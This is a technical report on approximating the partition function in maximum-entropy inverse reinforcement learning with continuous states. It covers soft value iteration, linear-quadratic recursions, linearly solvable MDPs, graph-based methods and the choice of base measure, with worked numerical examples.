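# Approximating the partition function in inverse reinforcement learning with continuous, high-dimensional states

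## Reward learning from demonstrations and its partition function

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function, which assigns higher numbers to better ways of acting, from observed behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for behaviour that scores well under a known reward. Control theorists call the same problem inverse optimal control. The most widely used probabilistic form of IRL contains an integral, called the partition function, over every trajectory the demonstrator could have taken. Nobody can compute this integral exactly in most continuous control problems, so anyone who fits such a model must use a substitute.

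### States, trajectories and rewards

Take a car. Its state is the smallest set of variables that, together with the future control inputs, determines everything the car does next. For driving in a city, according to Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, position, orientation and velocity may be enough, and the engine and suspension can stay out of the model. The action at each time step is a steering angle and an acceleration. A dynamics function F turns the last state and the new action into the next state:

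x_t = F(x_{t−1}, u_t)

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, work in this setting, with continuous states and actions, a fixed number of steps T, and no randomness in F. The starting state x₀ and the control sequence u = (u₁, …, u_T) therefore determine every later state. Once x₀ is fixed, a trajectory τ (the whole sequence of states and actions) has only as many degrees of freedom as the controls. Five seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, with two controls per decision, gives d = 100 degrees of freedom.

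A feature is a measured property of a trajectory, such as average jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) or mean squared distance from the centre of the lane. The usual reward is a weighted sum of features,

R(τ, θ) = θᵀf(τ),

where f(τ) lists the features and θ their weights. A driver who dislikes jerk has a negative weight on it.

Engineers often choose θ by hand, but this becomes awkward as the reward gains terms. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a freeway. The car receives +1 for each action that brings its speed closer to that of the car beside it, and −1 for each action that moves it further away. This reward omits the gaps to the cars in front and behind, and each addition needs its own weight and another round of tuning. Recordings of real merges already exist, so one can try to estimate the weights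 from them.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Without further assumptions, the estimation problem has no unique answer. A reward of zero for every trajectory makes them all optimal, including the demonstrated ones. Doubling a reward or adding a constant to it also does not change which trajectory is best.

Potentials give a larger family of equivalent rewards. For any function Φ of the state, we can add Φ(s_t) − γΦ(s_{t+1}) to the reward at each step, where γ discounts later rewards. Over a long trajectory, the discounted terms cancel in pairs and leave only Φ(s₀), which is the same for every trajectory from that start. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) sets out the exact result for discounted, infinite-horizon problems with finitely many actions and a demonstrator who chooses with some randomness. In this setting, two rewards produce the same behaviour if and only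 if they differ by a term of this kind (or its expected value, if the dynamics are random), so more data of the same sort cannot separate them.

Whether this matters depends on how the reward will be used. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that rewards that predict the same behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour once the dynamics change. In their extreme case, the reward of an action is the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it, which fits the data perfectly but is generally not the true reward. The common remedy is to restrict the form of the reward in advance, for instance to a few named features. This leaves far fewer candidate rewards, but a wrong restriction yields a wrong reward that may still fit well.

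### The maximum-entropy model

A further difficulty is that people do not drive optimally under any simple reward. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) dealt with both problems in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by modelling a probability distribution over whole trajectories. They required the distribution's expected features to equal the average features f̄ of the demonstrations. Many distributions satisfy this constraint, so they chose the one with the highest entropy because it adds no assumptions beyond the match.

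The form of the answer follows in a few lines. Maximise −∫p(τ) log p(τ) dτ, subject to ∫p(τ) f(τ) dτ = f̄ and ∫p(τ) dτ = 1. Attach a multiplier θ to the first constraint and η to the second, and set the derivative with respect to p(τ) to zero:

−log p(τ) − 1 + θᵀf(τ) + η = 0

So p(τ) is proportional to exp(θᵀf(τ)), and the multipliers have turned into reward weights. With the constant written out, the model is

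P(τ | θ) = exp(R(τ, θ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = ∫ exp(R(τ, θ)) dτ.

Z(θ) is the partition function. In the car example, it is an integral over all control sequences u. Integrating over u gives equal volumes of control space equal weight before the reward is applied, which is one of several possible choices of base measure.

Under this model, two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. These comparisons do not require Z, which cancels in the ratio of two trajectory probabilities at a fixed θ. Demonstrations from this model also carry information about the scale of the reward, unlike those from a perfectly optimal demonstrator. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying the reward by a number above one tends to make the behaviour less random.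 Some papers write exp(βR), where β is a rationality factor. Doubling β and halving all the weights leaves the trajectory distribution unchanged, so demonstrations determine only the product, and this report uses β = 1.

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, over a discrete road network of more than 300,000 segments. On withheld trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route. Rawat and Rust say the largest published application they know of since then is a 2024 model of route preferences for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters and 110 million trips, and they report a 16–24% improvement in route quality. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) and *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement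 Learning* (2026) both build on the 2008 formula.

The formula requires deterministic dynamics. Gleave and Toyer give a counterexample in which an agent can take a safe path to a reward of 1, or a shortcut that reaches the same reward half the time and otherwise incurs a penalty of 100. The obvious way to extend the formula to random dynamics is to multiply exp(R) by the transition probabilities. But this treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can choose, with a penalty of only log 2 units of reward, so the model can predict that the agent will take the shortcut. A later version of the theory, based on causal entropy, removes the error by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices. The two versions are equivalent when the dynamics are deterministic.

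### Why learning needs the partition function

Given N demonstrations τ₁, …, τ_N from the same starting state, the average log-likelihood is

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ R(τᵢ, θ) − log Z(θ).

If the demonstrations start from different states or in different traffic, each has its own partition function, and the last term becomes an average of log Zᵢ(θ). All the demonstrations share the same weights θ.

For a linear reward the gradient of the first term is simply f̄, the average features of the demonstrations. For the second term, differentiate under the integral:

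∇ log Z(θ) = (1/Z(θ)) ∫ f(τ) exp(θᵀf(τ)) dτ = ∫ f(τ) P(τ | θ) dτ = E_θ[f]

Here E_θ[f] is the average of the features over trajectories drawn from the current model. Together,

∇L(θ) = f̄ − E_θ[f].

If the demonstrated car jerks less on average than the model predicts, the gradient lowers the weight on jerk, and the fit stops changing when the demonstrated and predicted feature averages agree. If the true reward is linear in the same features, the learned behaviour then has the same expected reward as the demonstrator's, even if the learned weights are wrong. Gammelli and colleagues give the approximate version, in which a feature mismatch of at most ε lowers expected reward by at most ε, provided the true weight vector has length at most one.

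For rewards linear in θ, differentiating again shows that the Hessian of log Z is the covariance matrix of the features under the model. Covariance matrices are positive semidefinite, so L is concave and any local maximum is global. For a nonlinear reward, such as a neural network, the gradient has the same form, with ∇R(τ, θ) in place of f(τ), but L is no longer guaranteed to be concave and the feature-matching justification no longer applies. Gleave and Toyer judge that the method still appears to work well in practice.

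E_θ[f] is the term that takes the most computation. The first term can be computed once from the recordings, but E_θ[f] depends on the model at the current θ, so it changes with every update. One can obtain it by differentiating log Z with respect to θ, or by sampling trajectories from P(τ | θ) and averaging their features. Both approaches take a lot of computation. Gleave and Toyer show that, with deterministic dynamics and a fixed start, log Z equals the maximum achievable sum of expected reward and entropy from that start. Computing log Z therefore means solving a control problem, and learning means solving a new one after each change to the reward. Levine and Koltun observe that the computation exact methods need grows exponentially with the dimension of the state.

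### A quadratic example with a known answer

A case in which Z is known exactly makes it possible to see what an approximation does to the learned reward. The example and the numbers below are a constructed illustration, not a published experiment. Let the only feature be control effort:

R(u, θ) = −θ‖u‖²/2, with θ > 0 and u a vector of d controls.

The exponential of this reward is a product of d one-dimensional Gaussian curves, each with integral √(2π/θ). Hence

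Z(θ) = (2π/θ)^(d/2),

and under the model each control is an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/θ. Write m for the mean squared norm of the demonstrated controls, m = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖². Then

L(θ) = −θm/2 + (d/2) log θ − (d/2) log 2π.

The derivative is −m/2 + d/(2θ), and it vanishes at

θ = d/m.

The second derivative, −d/(2θ²), is negative, so this is the maximum. Features also match at this point, because the model's expected squared norm, d/θ, equals m. With d = 100 controls and m = 25, the estimate is θ = 4, which gives each control a standard deviation of 0.5.

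θ can be identified here because the demonstrator is imperfect. A perfect minimiser of effort would apply no control, and every positive θ would explain that equally well. The scatter of the controls around zero determines θ, with less scatter giving a larger θ.

Without Z, the objective is just the average reward of the demonstrations, −θm/2, which over θ ≥ 0 is largest at θ = 0. This gives the degenerate zero reward, under which all behaviour is equally good. In the full likelihood, the term (d/2) log θ prevents this, and it comes entirely from the partition function. If a feature had a positive average, its weight would instead grow without limit. Both failures occur because the objective no longer includes Z, which penalises the model for assigning reward to trajectories nobody demonstrated.

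### Which errors distort the learned reward

Suppose an approximation gives log Z(θ) + e(θ) in place of log Z(θ). The gradient the learner follows is then

f̄ − E_θ[f] − ∇e(θ).

The error e affects the learned reward only through its slope with respect to θ. If e is the same for all θ, the learned reward is exactly right, however large e is and even if e differs between demonstrations. Even a small error shifts the learned reward if it changes with θ.

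In the quadratic example, with d = 100 and m = 25, the exact value of log Z at θ = 4 is about 22.6. Several wrong versions of it give these results:

| What replaces log Z(θ) | Error in log Z at θ = 4 | Learned θ |
|---|---|---|
| The exact value | 0 | 4 |
| The exact value plus 1000 | 1000 | 4 |
| The exact value plus 2.5θ | 10 | 3.33 |
| The formula with 80 controls in place of 100 | −4.5 | 3.2 |
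| Nothing (Z left out) | −22.6 | 0 |

An error in log Z affects the estimate only if it varies with θ. A constant error of 1000, which is a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ in Z, leaves the estimate unchanged, but an error of 4.5 lowers it by a fifth because it comes from missing controls whose contribution varies with θ.

A small error e shifts the learned weights from the exact solution by approximately −C⁻¹∇e, where C is the covariance matrix of the features under the model. In the example, C is d/(2θ²) = 3.125, and both the 2.5θ error and the missing controls have slope 2.5 at θ = 4. The predicted shift is −0.8 for each, close to the actual shifts of −0.67 and −0.8. With several features, the same slope error most shifts the combinations of weights whose features hardly vary under the model, because the demonstrations constrain the reward least there.

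The rule applies only to the learned θ. A constant error still makes the reported log-likelihood wrong, so two models can be ranked in the wrong order on held-out demonstrations if their partition functions were approximated differently, even when both have learned the right weights.

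## Why exact computation fails in continuous spaces, and when it works

The integral that defines Z runs over every control in the sequence at once, which for five seconds of driving means 100 dimensions. But the controls chosen so far affect later rewards only through the current state, so the integral splits into a chain of one-step integrals. Soft value iteration, the standard exact method, computes these from the last step to the first.

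### Soft value iteration

Suppose the total reward is a sum of one-step rewards r(x_t, u_t), each depending on a control and the state it leads to. Let V_t(x) be the log partition function of the steps that remain after time t, starting from state x. Nothing remains after the last step, so V_T(x) = 0. Then, for t = T, T−1, …, 1 and for every state x, compute

Q_t(x, u) = r(x′, u) + V_t(x′), where x′ = F(x, u)

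V_{t−1}(x) = log ∫ exp(Q_t(x, u)) du

Q_t is the score of a single control, and V_{t−1} combines the scores of all controls. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, call this combination a softened maximum. Replacing it with an ordinary maximum gives the classical algorithm for finding the best policy.

The last number computed, V_0(x₀), is log Z. With two steps,

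exp V_0(x₀) = ∫ exp(r(x₁, u₁)) [ ∫ exp(r(x₂, u₂)) du₂ ] du₁ = ∫∫ exp(r(x₁, u₁) + r(x₂, u₂)) du₂ du₁ = Z.

The first reward can move inside the inner integral because it does not depend on u₂. The same rearrangement works for longer horizons. In the quadratic example, the reward does not depend on the state, so every V_t is a constant, and each step with two controls adds log(2π/θ). At θ = 4 that is 0.45 per step, and fifty steps give the 22.6 found earlier.

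The backward pass also gives the policy, in which control u has density exp(Q_t(x, u) − V_{t−1}(x)) in state x. Multiplying these densities along a trajectory cancels the intermediate values and leaves exp(R)/Z. To get the gradient, Ziebart and colleagues add a forward pass that starts at x₀, propagates probability under the policy, and averages the features over the states and controls visited to get E_θ[f].

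If the dynamics are random, V_t(x′) is replaced by its average over possible next states, which gives the causal-entropy version of the model. V_0 is then no longer the log of an integral over trajectories, because the procedure averages logarithms where such an integral would average exponentials. The identity V_0(x₀) = log Z therefore holds only for deterministic dynamics.

### The cost of a grid

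With continuous states, V_t is a function rather than a finite list of numbers, so the obvious approach is to store it on a grid. For n state dimensions, p controls per step, T steps and k levels per state dimension and control, soft value iteration needs about T·k^(n+p) evaluations, while a grid over whole control sequences needs k^(Tp). A car with four state variables, two controls, ten levels and fifty steps needs 5 × 10⁷ evaluations with soft value iteration and 10¹⁰⁰ with a grid over control sequences. Exact computation on a grid is practical for a problem this small, with up to about thirty levels.

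Exact computation on a grid is infeasible for a robot arm with seven joints. The arm's state has 14 dimensions, an angle and a velocity for each joint, so ten levels per dimension give 10¹⁴ cells. Storing one eight-byte value per cell takes 800 terabytes for a single time step. Seven torques at ten levels each give 10⁷ possible controls per cell, so each time step requires 10²¹ evaluations. A machine doing 10¹⁵ evaluations per second would need about 12 days per time step. These figures are rough, but no plausible hardware would make the computation feasible. In one arm experiment discussed below, a grid-based method went no further than two links.

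Kang gives the general rule that a grid of spacing h over n dimensions has on the order of h⁻ⁿ points. Econometricians have tried smoother approximations, adaptive partitions, merged states and neural networks. Kang judges that these methods make larger problems feasible but do not change the scaling.

A grid of ten levels is also coarse, since neighbouring levels are 36 degrees apart over a full turn of a joint. The quadratic example shows how a coarse grid affects the learned reward. The constructed calculation below keeps d = 100 and m = 25, so the right answer is θ = 4 and each control has a standard deviation of 0.5, but it replaces the integral over each control with a sum over grid points, one of them at zero.

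| Grid spacing | Learned θ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 3.63 |
| 2 | 1.70 |

With a spacing of 2, the model's only available controls are zero and values much larger than the demonstrator's. To match the observed average effort, it has to assign the large values fairly high probability, which forces θ down. A sharper reward concentrates the controls more tightly, so it requires a finer grid.

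The computation needed to integrate directly over trajectories does not depend on the state dimension n. For the arm over fifty steps, the integral has 350 dimensions, far too many for a grid, but evaluating the reward of any single trajectory takes only one simulation. Most approximations therefore start from this form, although the error of sampling methods also tends to grow with the number of dimensions.

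### Linear dynamics and quadratic rewards

There is an important case in which no grid is necessary, because every V_t is a quadratic function that a few matrices describe completely. One step is enough to see why. Let the state and the control be single numbers, with x₁ = x₀ + u and reward −(θx₁² + u²)/2. Completing the square in u gives

θ(x₀ + u)² + u² = (1 + θ)(u + θx₀/(1 + θ))² + θx₀²/(1 + θ).

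The first term on the right integrates as a Gaussian and the second does not involve u. Hence

Z = √(2π/(1 + θ)) · exp(−θx₀²/(2(1 + θ))).

The exponential factor is the exponentiated reward of the best control, u = −θx₀/(1 + θ). The square root measures how much the demonstrator can deviate from that control while losing little reward, and it shrinks as θ grows. Under the model, the control is Gaussian, centered on the best one, with variance 1/(1 + θ).

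Both factors of Z affect the estimate of θ. Suppose the demonstrations start at x₀ = 2 and end with an average x₁² of 0.5. The model's average x₁² is x₀²/(1 + θ)² + 1/(1 + θ), which equals 0.5 at θ = 3. Without the square-root factor in Z, the same data would give θ of about 1.83.

This mistake is easy to make because published formulas often omit the term. Ziebart and colleagues write their value function as a quadratic plus "const", which is harmless for their method because the constant does not depend on the state and cancels from the action probabilities. But the constant does depend on θ, so anyone who needs log Z itself has to compute it.

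For the general case, let x_t = Ax_{t−1} + Bu_t, with reward −(x_tᵀWx_t + u_tᵀMu_t)/2 at each step. The matrices W and M contain the weights to be learned. Write V_t(x) = −xᵀP_t x/2 + c_t, start from P_T = 0 and c_T = 0, and work backwards:

S_t = W + P_t

H_t = M + BᵀS_tB

G_t = BᵀS_tA

P_{t−1} = AᵀS_tA − G_tᵀH_t⁻¹G_t

c_{t−1} = c_t + (p/2) log 2π − ½ log det H_t

At the end, log Z = −x₀ᵀP_0x₀/2 + c_0. In state x the model's control has mean −H_t⁻¹G_tx and covariance H_t⁻¹. Setting A = B = M = 1 and W = θ for a single step recovers the formula above. Gaussian noise in the dynamics leaves P_t and the control distribution unchanged. H_t must be positive definite at every step, or the integral is infinite.

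Two details in the published versions can cause implementation errors. The updates in the 2010 paper leave the control weights out of the matrix that corresponds to H_t, although the formula just above them includes those weights. *Intent Prediction and Trajectory Forecasting via Predictive Inverse Linear-Quadratic Regulation* (Monfort, Liu and Ziebart, 2015) includes the control weights in the updates, but its "cost" enters Q with a plus sign, so the cost matrices have to be negative definite for the integral to exist.

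The amount of computation grows linearly with the horizon and roughly with the cube of the matrix dimensions. For the arm, one 14 × 14 matrix per step replaces the 10¹⁴ cells. Monfort and colleagues used the method to predict where a person's hand was heading in depth-camera recordings. Their state had ten numbers: position, velocity and acceleration in three directions, plus a constant 1 that lets the quadratic form include linear terms. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues used a linearised helicopter simulator to generate five deliberately imperfect hovering flights of 100 steps each, and learned a cost function from them. The optimal controller for the learned cost did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost. A competing method that looked for a cost under which the flights were optimal did badly, because no such cost reproduced their features.

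Requiring linear dynamics and quadratic rewards severely limits the model. A car approaching a parked van can pass on the left or the right, but the model's distribution is a single Gaussian, which puts the most probability on an average of the two. A quadratic reward learned around one path also does not readily carry over to other states when the task is not truly quadratic, as Levine and Koltun point out. Mehr, Wang and colleagues extend the recursion to several interacting agents. Their solution is exact in the linear-quadratic-Gaussian case, but for nonlinear systems their iterative version finds only local solutions. For most robots, then, the linear-quadratic formula is useful for building local approximations but does not model the whole problem.

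### Learning the value function first

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, found another class of problems that avoids the long integral, and it includes many nonlinear systems. Their starting point is the passive dynamics ρ(x′|x), the distribution of next states when nobody applies control. The controller may replace ρ with another distribution, at a cost equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a measure of how far one distribution departs from the other. There is also a cost ℓ(x) for being in each state. For tasks that end when the system reaches a goal, let z(x) = exp(V(x)), where V is minus the lowest achievable expected cost. Then

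z(x) = exp(−ℓ(x)) ∫ ρ(x′|x) z(x′) dx′.

This equation is linear in z, so problems of this class are called linearly solvable. The optimal controller moves to x′ with probability proportional to ρ(x′|x)z(x′). Under this controller, a trajectory's probability is its probability under the passive dynamics times exp(−total state cost), divided by z(x₀), which normalises the distribution. So z is a partition function whose base measure is the passive dynamics. Dvijotham and Todorov conclude that the 2008 maximum-entropy model is the special case in which the passive dynamics are uniform.

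Solving for z given ℓ is still a forward control problem. The gain comes from reversing the order and learning V before the cost. Given observed transitions from x_i to x_i′, the log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

Σᵢ [ V(x_i′) − log ∫ ρ(x′|x_i) exp(V(x′)) dx′ ].

Every integral here covers one step from a state in the data. The expression is concave in V, and if V is a weighted sum of fixed features, it is also concave in the weights. Given V, the cost is ℓ(x) = log ∫ ρ(x′|x) exp(V(x′)) dx′ − V(x). The learner never has to integrate over trajectories or solve a control problem.

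In a grid world, this method gave the same result as maximum-entropy learning about 20 times faster. On an inverted pendulum with a 70 × 70 grid of states, its policy had an average cost of 13.06, against 41.15 and 57.21 for two earlier IRL methods. This comparison favors the new method, because the pendulum belongs to the class of problems it assumes and one competitor was restricted to ten action levels to limit its running time. A harder test used 12,000 transitions from a pendulum swinging like a metronome. A table of values did poorly, while ten Gaussian basis functions did well once the algorithm had adapted their positions and shapes. All the pendulum tests had two-dimensional states.

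The method needs features for the value function, which are harder to choose than features for the reward. Jerk and distance from the lane centre are natural reward features, but the value of a state depends on everything that can happen afterwards. Levine and Koltun object that good value features are difficult to construct and do not transfer between domains. Dvijotham and Todorov had anticipated this objection, arguing that methods that learn reward weights must solve the forward problem, which in a large state space also requires features for values or policies. Their reply is fair, but it does not cover methods that avoid value functions altogether, such as Levine and Koltun's own. The method also requires a user who wants weights on named reward features to fit them to ℓ afterwards.

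The passive dynamics must also be known, and noise and controls must act in the same subspace, which *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) identifies as the key restriction. Random torques at an arm's motors satisfy it, but a crosswind on a car does not, because the driver has no control that pushes the car directly sideways. Finally, the one-step integral can itself be hard to compute. The 2010 experiments evaluated it on a small grid around the expected next state. The 2010 paper says this will not be feasible in high dimensions and suggests using numerical formulas designed for Gaussian integrals there.

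### Graphs and fitted values

If a full grid is too large, one can keep only the states that seem likely to matter. Byravan, Monfort and colleagues did this for two real seven-joint arms in *Graph-Based Inverse Optimal Control for Robot Manipulation* (2015). They drew 210,000 joint configurations around the straight line from start to goal, spreading them more widely near the middle, and connected each to its 15 nearest neighbours. They then matched each demonstration to a nearby path through the graph, ran exact maximum-entropy learning on the graph, and smoothed the resulting paths with a local optimiser.

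Most of the reduction comes from leaving out velocities, which shrinks a grid with ten levels per dimension from 10¹⁴ cells to 10⁷. Random sampling cuts the number by a further factor of about 50. Without velocities, the graph cannot represent smoothness well, so the researchers set the smoothness cost by hand and learned only preferences that depend on the arm's position.

One task was to carry a cup without passing over a laptop. On held-out scenes, the arm was above electronic devices at 1.2% of trajectory points, compared with 2.1% for the human demonstrators and 17.3% for a standard planner that accounted only for obstacles. The figure for the lowest-cost path through the graph, before smoothing, was 11.1%. Learning the cost function with the local optimiser alone did not converge. The coarse graph evidently captured choices between routes that local learning missed. But Z is a sum over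 paths in this graph, and a region with more nodes contributes more paths. The method also needs a new graph for every task, and Byravan and colleagues doubt that the sampling will scale to much higher dimensions.

*Softstar*, by Monfort, Lake and colleagues (2015), uses search to decide which parts of a graph to visit. It adapts A*, a shortest-path algorithm that uses a lower bound on the remaining distance to decide where to look next. A shortest-path search can discard a path once it has found a better one, but every path contributes something to Z. Softstar therefore keeps a running bound on the total contribution of the paths it has not explored, and stops when the bound is small enough. It was tested on drawing letters, with up to about 9.5 million states, and on ball movements in professional football, with about 2 million. Training took 5 hours for the letters and 12 for football,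 compared with 10 and 20 for an approximate maximum-entropy method that Huang, Farahmand, Kitani and Bagnell published the same year, and the test likelihood improved faster. The guarantee is useful, but it applies to graphs that are already discrete. If many paths have similar rewards, no small set of them accounts for most of Z, and the search has to visit much of the graph.

The remaining option is to keep the continuous state space and replace the table of V with a fitted function, such as a neural network. Each backward step computes V_{t−1} at a sample of states and fits the function to the results. Changing V_t by at most ε everywhere changes V_{t−1} by at most ε, so errors can add up over the steps but do not multiply. An error of 0.1 at each of fifty steps can put log Z off by 5. This bound holds only if the fit is accurate at every state the controls can reach, which fitting to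 a sample of states cannot guarantee.

Fitting can fail more severely in infinite-horizon problems, because the fitted function appears on both sides of the equation. Kang gives an example with two states, no rewards and a discount factor of 0.99. State 1 always leads to state 2, which leads to itself, and the fitted values are w and 2w. The correct answer is w = 0. But at state 1 the estimate is w and its target is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, so each update there pushes w further from zero. If 99% of the data come from state 1, w grows without limit. Freezing the target while refitting the function is more stable, but Kang shows that this converges to the correct values only under extra conditions, including that the chosen family of functions can represent them.

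### Size, dynamics and repetition

Papers on IRL often describe exact computation as intractable without separating three different obstacles. One is the size of the integral. Another is that the dynamics may be unknown, so that nobody can say where an undemonstrated control would lead. The third is repetition, since every new θ needs a new Z. The methods above deal with different obstacles:

| Method | Size of the integral | Dynamics | Work for each new θ |
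|---|---|---|---|
| Soft value iteration on a grid | Exponential in state and control dimensions | Must be known | A full backward pass |
| Linear-quadratic recursion | Cubic in state and control dimensions | Known and linear | A cheap backward pass |
| Linearly solvable problems | One-step integrals only | Passive dynamics known | None; costs follow from the learned values |
| Sampled or searched graph | Depends on the states kept | Feasible moves known | A pass or search over the graph |
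| Fitted value function | Replaced by fitting error | Known, or recorded transitions | A new fit |

Repeating the computation for each update of θ matters only when a single pass is already slow. At 12 days per time step, the arm computation would take about 19 months for one value of θ over fifty steps, and more than 300 years for 200 updates. For the linear-quadratic recursion, the same 200 updates are trivial. Kang describes a method that avoids the nested loop by solving for θ and the value function together as one constrained optimisation. It works in low dimensions, but it still needs the dynamics, and a value function stored on a grid has as many unknowns as before.

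Unknown dynamics have to be estimated from data. An older econometric approach avoids solving the control problem repeatedly by first estimating the demonstrator's choice probabilities and then simulating forward. Kang notes that the simulation needs an estimate of the dynamics, and that without strong assumptions the error of this estimate falls only as N^(−c/n), where N is the number of observed transitions and c depends on how smooth the dynamics are. The amount of data needed, rather than the computation, therefore grows exponentially with n. With c = 2 and n = 14, halving the error takes 128 times as much data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (Dexter, Bello and Honorio, 2021) expresses unknown dynamics in a basis of orthonormal functions and proves bounds on the data and time its algorithm needs. Its experiments were synthetic.

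Recent exact methods mostly address finite problems. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) studies large populations whose members respond to one another's average behaviour. It derives an explicit log-partition objective and proves that gradient descent with a fixed step size converges, but it assumes finite sets of states and actions, a given transition rule, and known long-run averages of the expert's features. Guided cost learning and adversarial IRL, which Gleave and Toyer credit with reaching simulated continuous control, train a sampler instead of computing Z exactly.

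The main obstacle therefore depends on the application. An economist with a few state variables and only recorded choices may find the unknown dynamics hardest to handle. A robotics engineer usually has a simulator that approximates the dynamics well, and could tolerate evaluating Z repeatedly if each evaluation were fast. As of 2026, the engineer's main obstacle is still the size of the integral, unless the problem is small or close to linear-quadratic.

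## Fixing the set of trajectories and how they are weighted

The integral that defines Z depends on the set of trajectories the demonstrator could have taken and on the base measure, which sets how much each region of that set counts before reward is considered. If these are chosen wrongly, the learned reward will be wrong even when Z is computed exactly.

### Equal volume depends on the coordinates

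For a finite list of options, "no preference" means equal probability for each. A continuous space has no such default. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, derived continuous entropy as the limit of ever finer discrete sets, and found that the answer depends on how densely the discrete points fill each region. With that density written m(τ), the maximum-entropy model becomes

P(τ | θ) = m(τ) exp(R(τ, θ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = ∫ m(τ) exp(R(τ, θ)) dτ.

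If the reward is zero everywhere, the model is m, normalised. Jaynes warned that the conclusions depend on m and proposed deriving m from the symmetries of a problem. It is hard to see a symmetry that would decide between, say, a car's steering angles and its positions.

That choice matters. Let y = g(u) be the positions that result from the controls u. Small volumes are related by dy = |det J(u)| du, where J is the matrix of derivatives of g. A model that is uniform over positions therefore has, in terms of the controls,

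P(u | θ) ∝ exp(R(u, θ)) |det J(u)|.

This is the uniform-over-controls model with an extra reward term, log |det J(u)|, that has a fixed weight of 1. If det J is constant, as with linear dynamics, the term cancels. Otherwise log Z changes by log E_θ[|det J|], which generally varies with θ and so shifts the learned weights.

A constructed calculation for a simple car shows the size of the effect. At each step of length Δ, the acceleration sets a new speed v, the steering angle δ sets a new heading, and the car moves a distance vΔ. A small change in acceleration, da, moves the next position forward by Δ² da. A small change in steering, dδ, moves it sideways by v²Δ² dδ/(ℓ cos² δ), where ℓ is the distance between the axles. Multiplying the two and summing the logarithms over the steps gives

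log |det J| = constant + Σ_t (2 log v_t − 2 log cos δ_t).

Uniform weighting over paths thus favours fast driving and sharp steering. Over fifty steps, driving at 20 metres per second instead of 10 adds a hidden bonus of 100 ln 2, about 69 units of reward. A learner using this measure would have to offset the bonus with its weight on speed. If drivers vary mainly because they are imprecise with the wheel and pedals, volume in control space is a more natural measure.

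Controls can also be redundant. A seven-joint arm can move its hand along the same path in many ways, and a measure over joint torques counts them all. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) proposes using the entropy of the next states when several actions have the same effect.

If trajectories can differ in length, the choice of units affects how they are weighted. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) argues that switching from metres per second squared to feet per minute squared should not change the best policy. But the switch multiplies the numerical value of every acceleration by about 11,800, so each acceleration in each extra step adds about 9.4 to the log of the volume, which gives longer trajectories more weight. Variable length can also make Z infinite. In one of the paper's examples,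 n actions lead back to the same state and every move earns r, so the sum diverges once n·exp(r) reaches 1. At r = −1, three such actions are enough. Fixing the number of steps avoids both problems.

*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) makes the base measure explicit. Its model is the distribution that matches the demonstrated features while staying as close as possible, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to a chosen reference distribution. The reference can include a baseline policy, as it does in a variant called relative entropy IRL. Someone with a good description of ordinary driving could use it as the reference and learn only what the demonstrations add.

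### Counting candidates

With a finite candidate set, the base measure is the number of candidates in each region. Suppose 90 candidates keep the lane and 10 change it, and all candidates within a group have the same reward. Let D be the reward for changing lane minus the reward for keeping it. The model predicts

P(change) = 10 exp(D) / (90 + 10 exp(D)).

At D = 0, the predicted probability of a lane change is 10%. If the recorded drivers change lane half the time, fitting the reward gives exp(D) = 9, so D is about 2.2. The learned reward then strongly favours changing lane, even though the drivers may have been indifferent. On a new candidate set with 50 of each, the model predicts lane changes 90% of the time, and a planner that maximises the reward will always change lane. Doubling the number of lane-keeping candidates in the original set would raise D by 0.69 without any new data.

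A model from economics can explain the ln 9. Rawat and Rust describe how the same choice formula arises when each option receives a random bonus from an extreme-value distribution. If the bonuses are independent, the best of 90 averages ln 90 more than a single draw and the best of 10 averages ln 10 more, a difference of ln 9. Independent bonuses are plausible for a bus and a train, but much less so for two trajectories that differ by a centimetre.

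The larger volume is sometimes a necessary part of Z rather than an artefact. The square-root factor in the linear-quadratic formula is a volume of this kind, and Z is wrong without it. A model of imprecise execution should include volume, but volume is misleading when the person first picks a manoeuvre and then carries it out.

Mohammadpour and colleagues found the same effect in a choice between a single path and a state that leads to n equally good paths, where the single path gets probability 1/(n + 1). To correct this, they divide the entropy of the choice in each state by the logarithm of the number of actions there. The single path then gets probability 1/3 for every n above one, so the choice still favours the branch with more paths.

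### Discounting similar trajectories

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, address the problem by giving less weight to trajectories that resemble many others. Their model, LESS, is

P(τ | θ) ∝ exp(R(τ, θ)) / ∫ s(f(τ), f(τ′)) dτ′.

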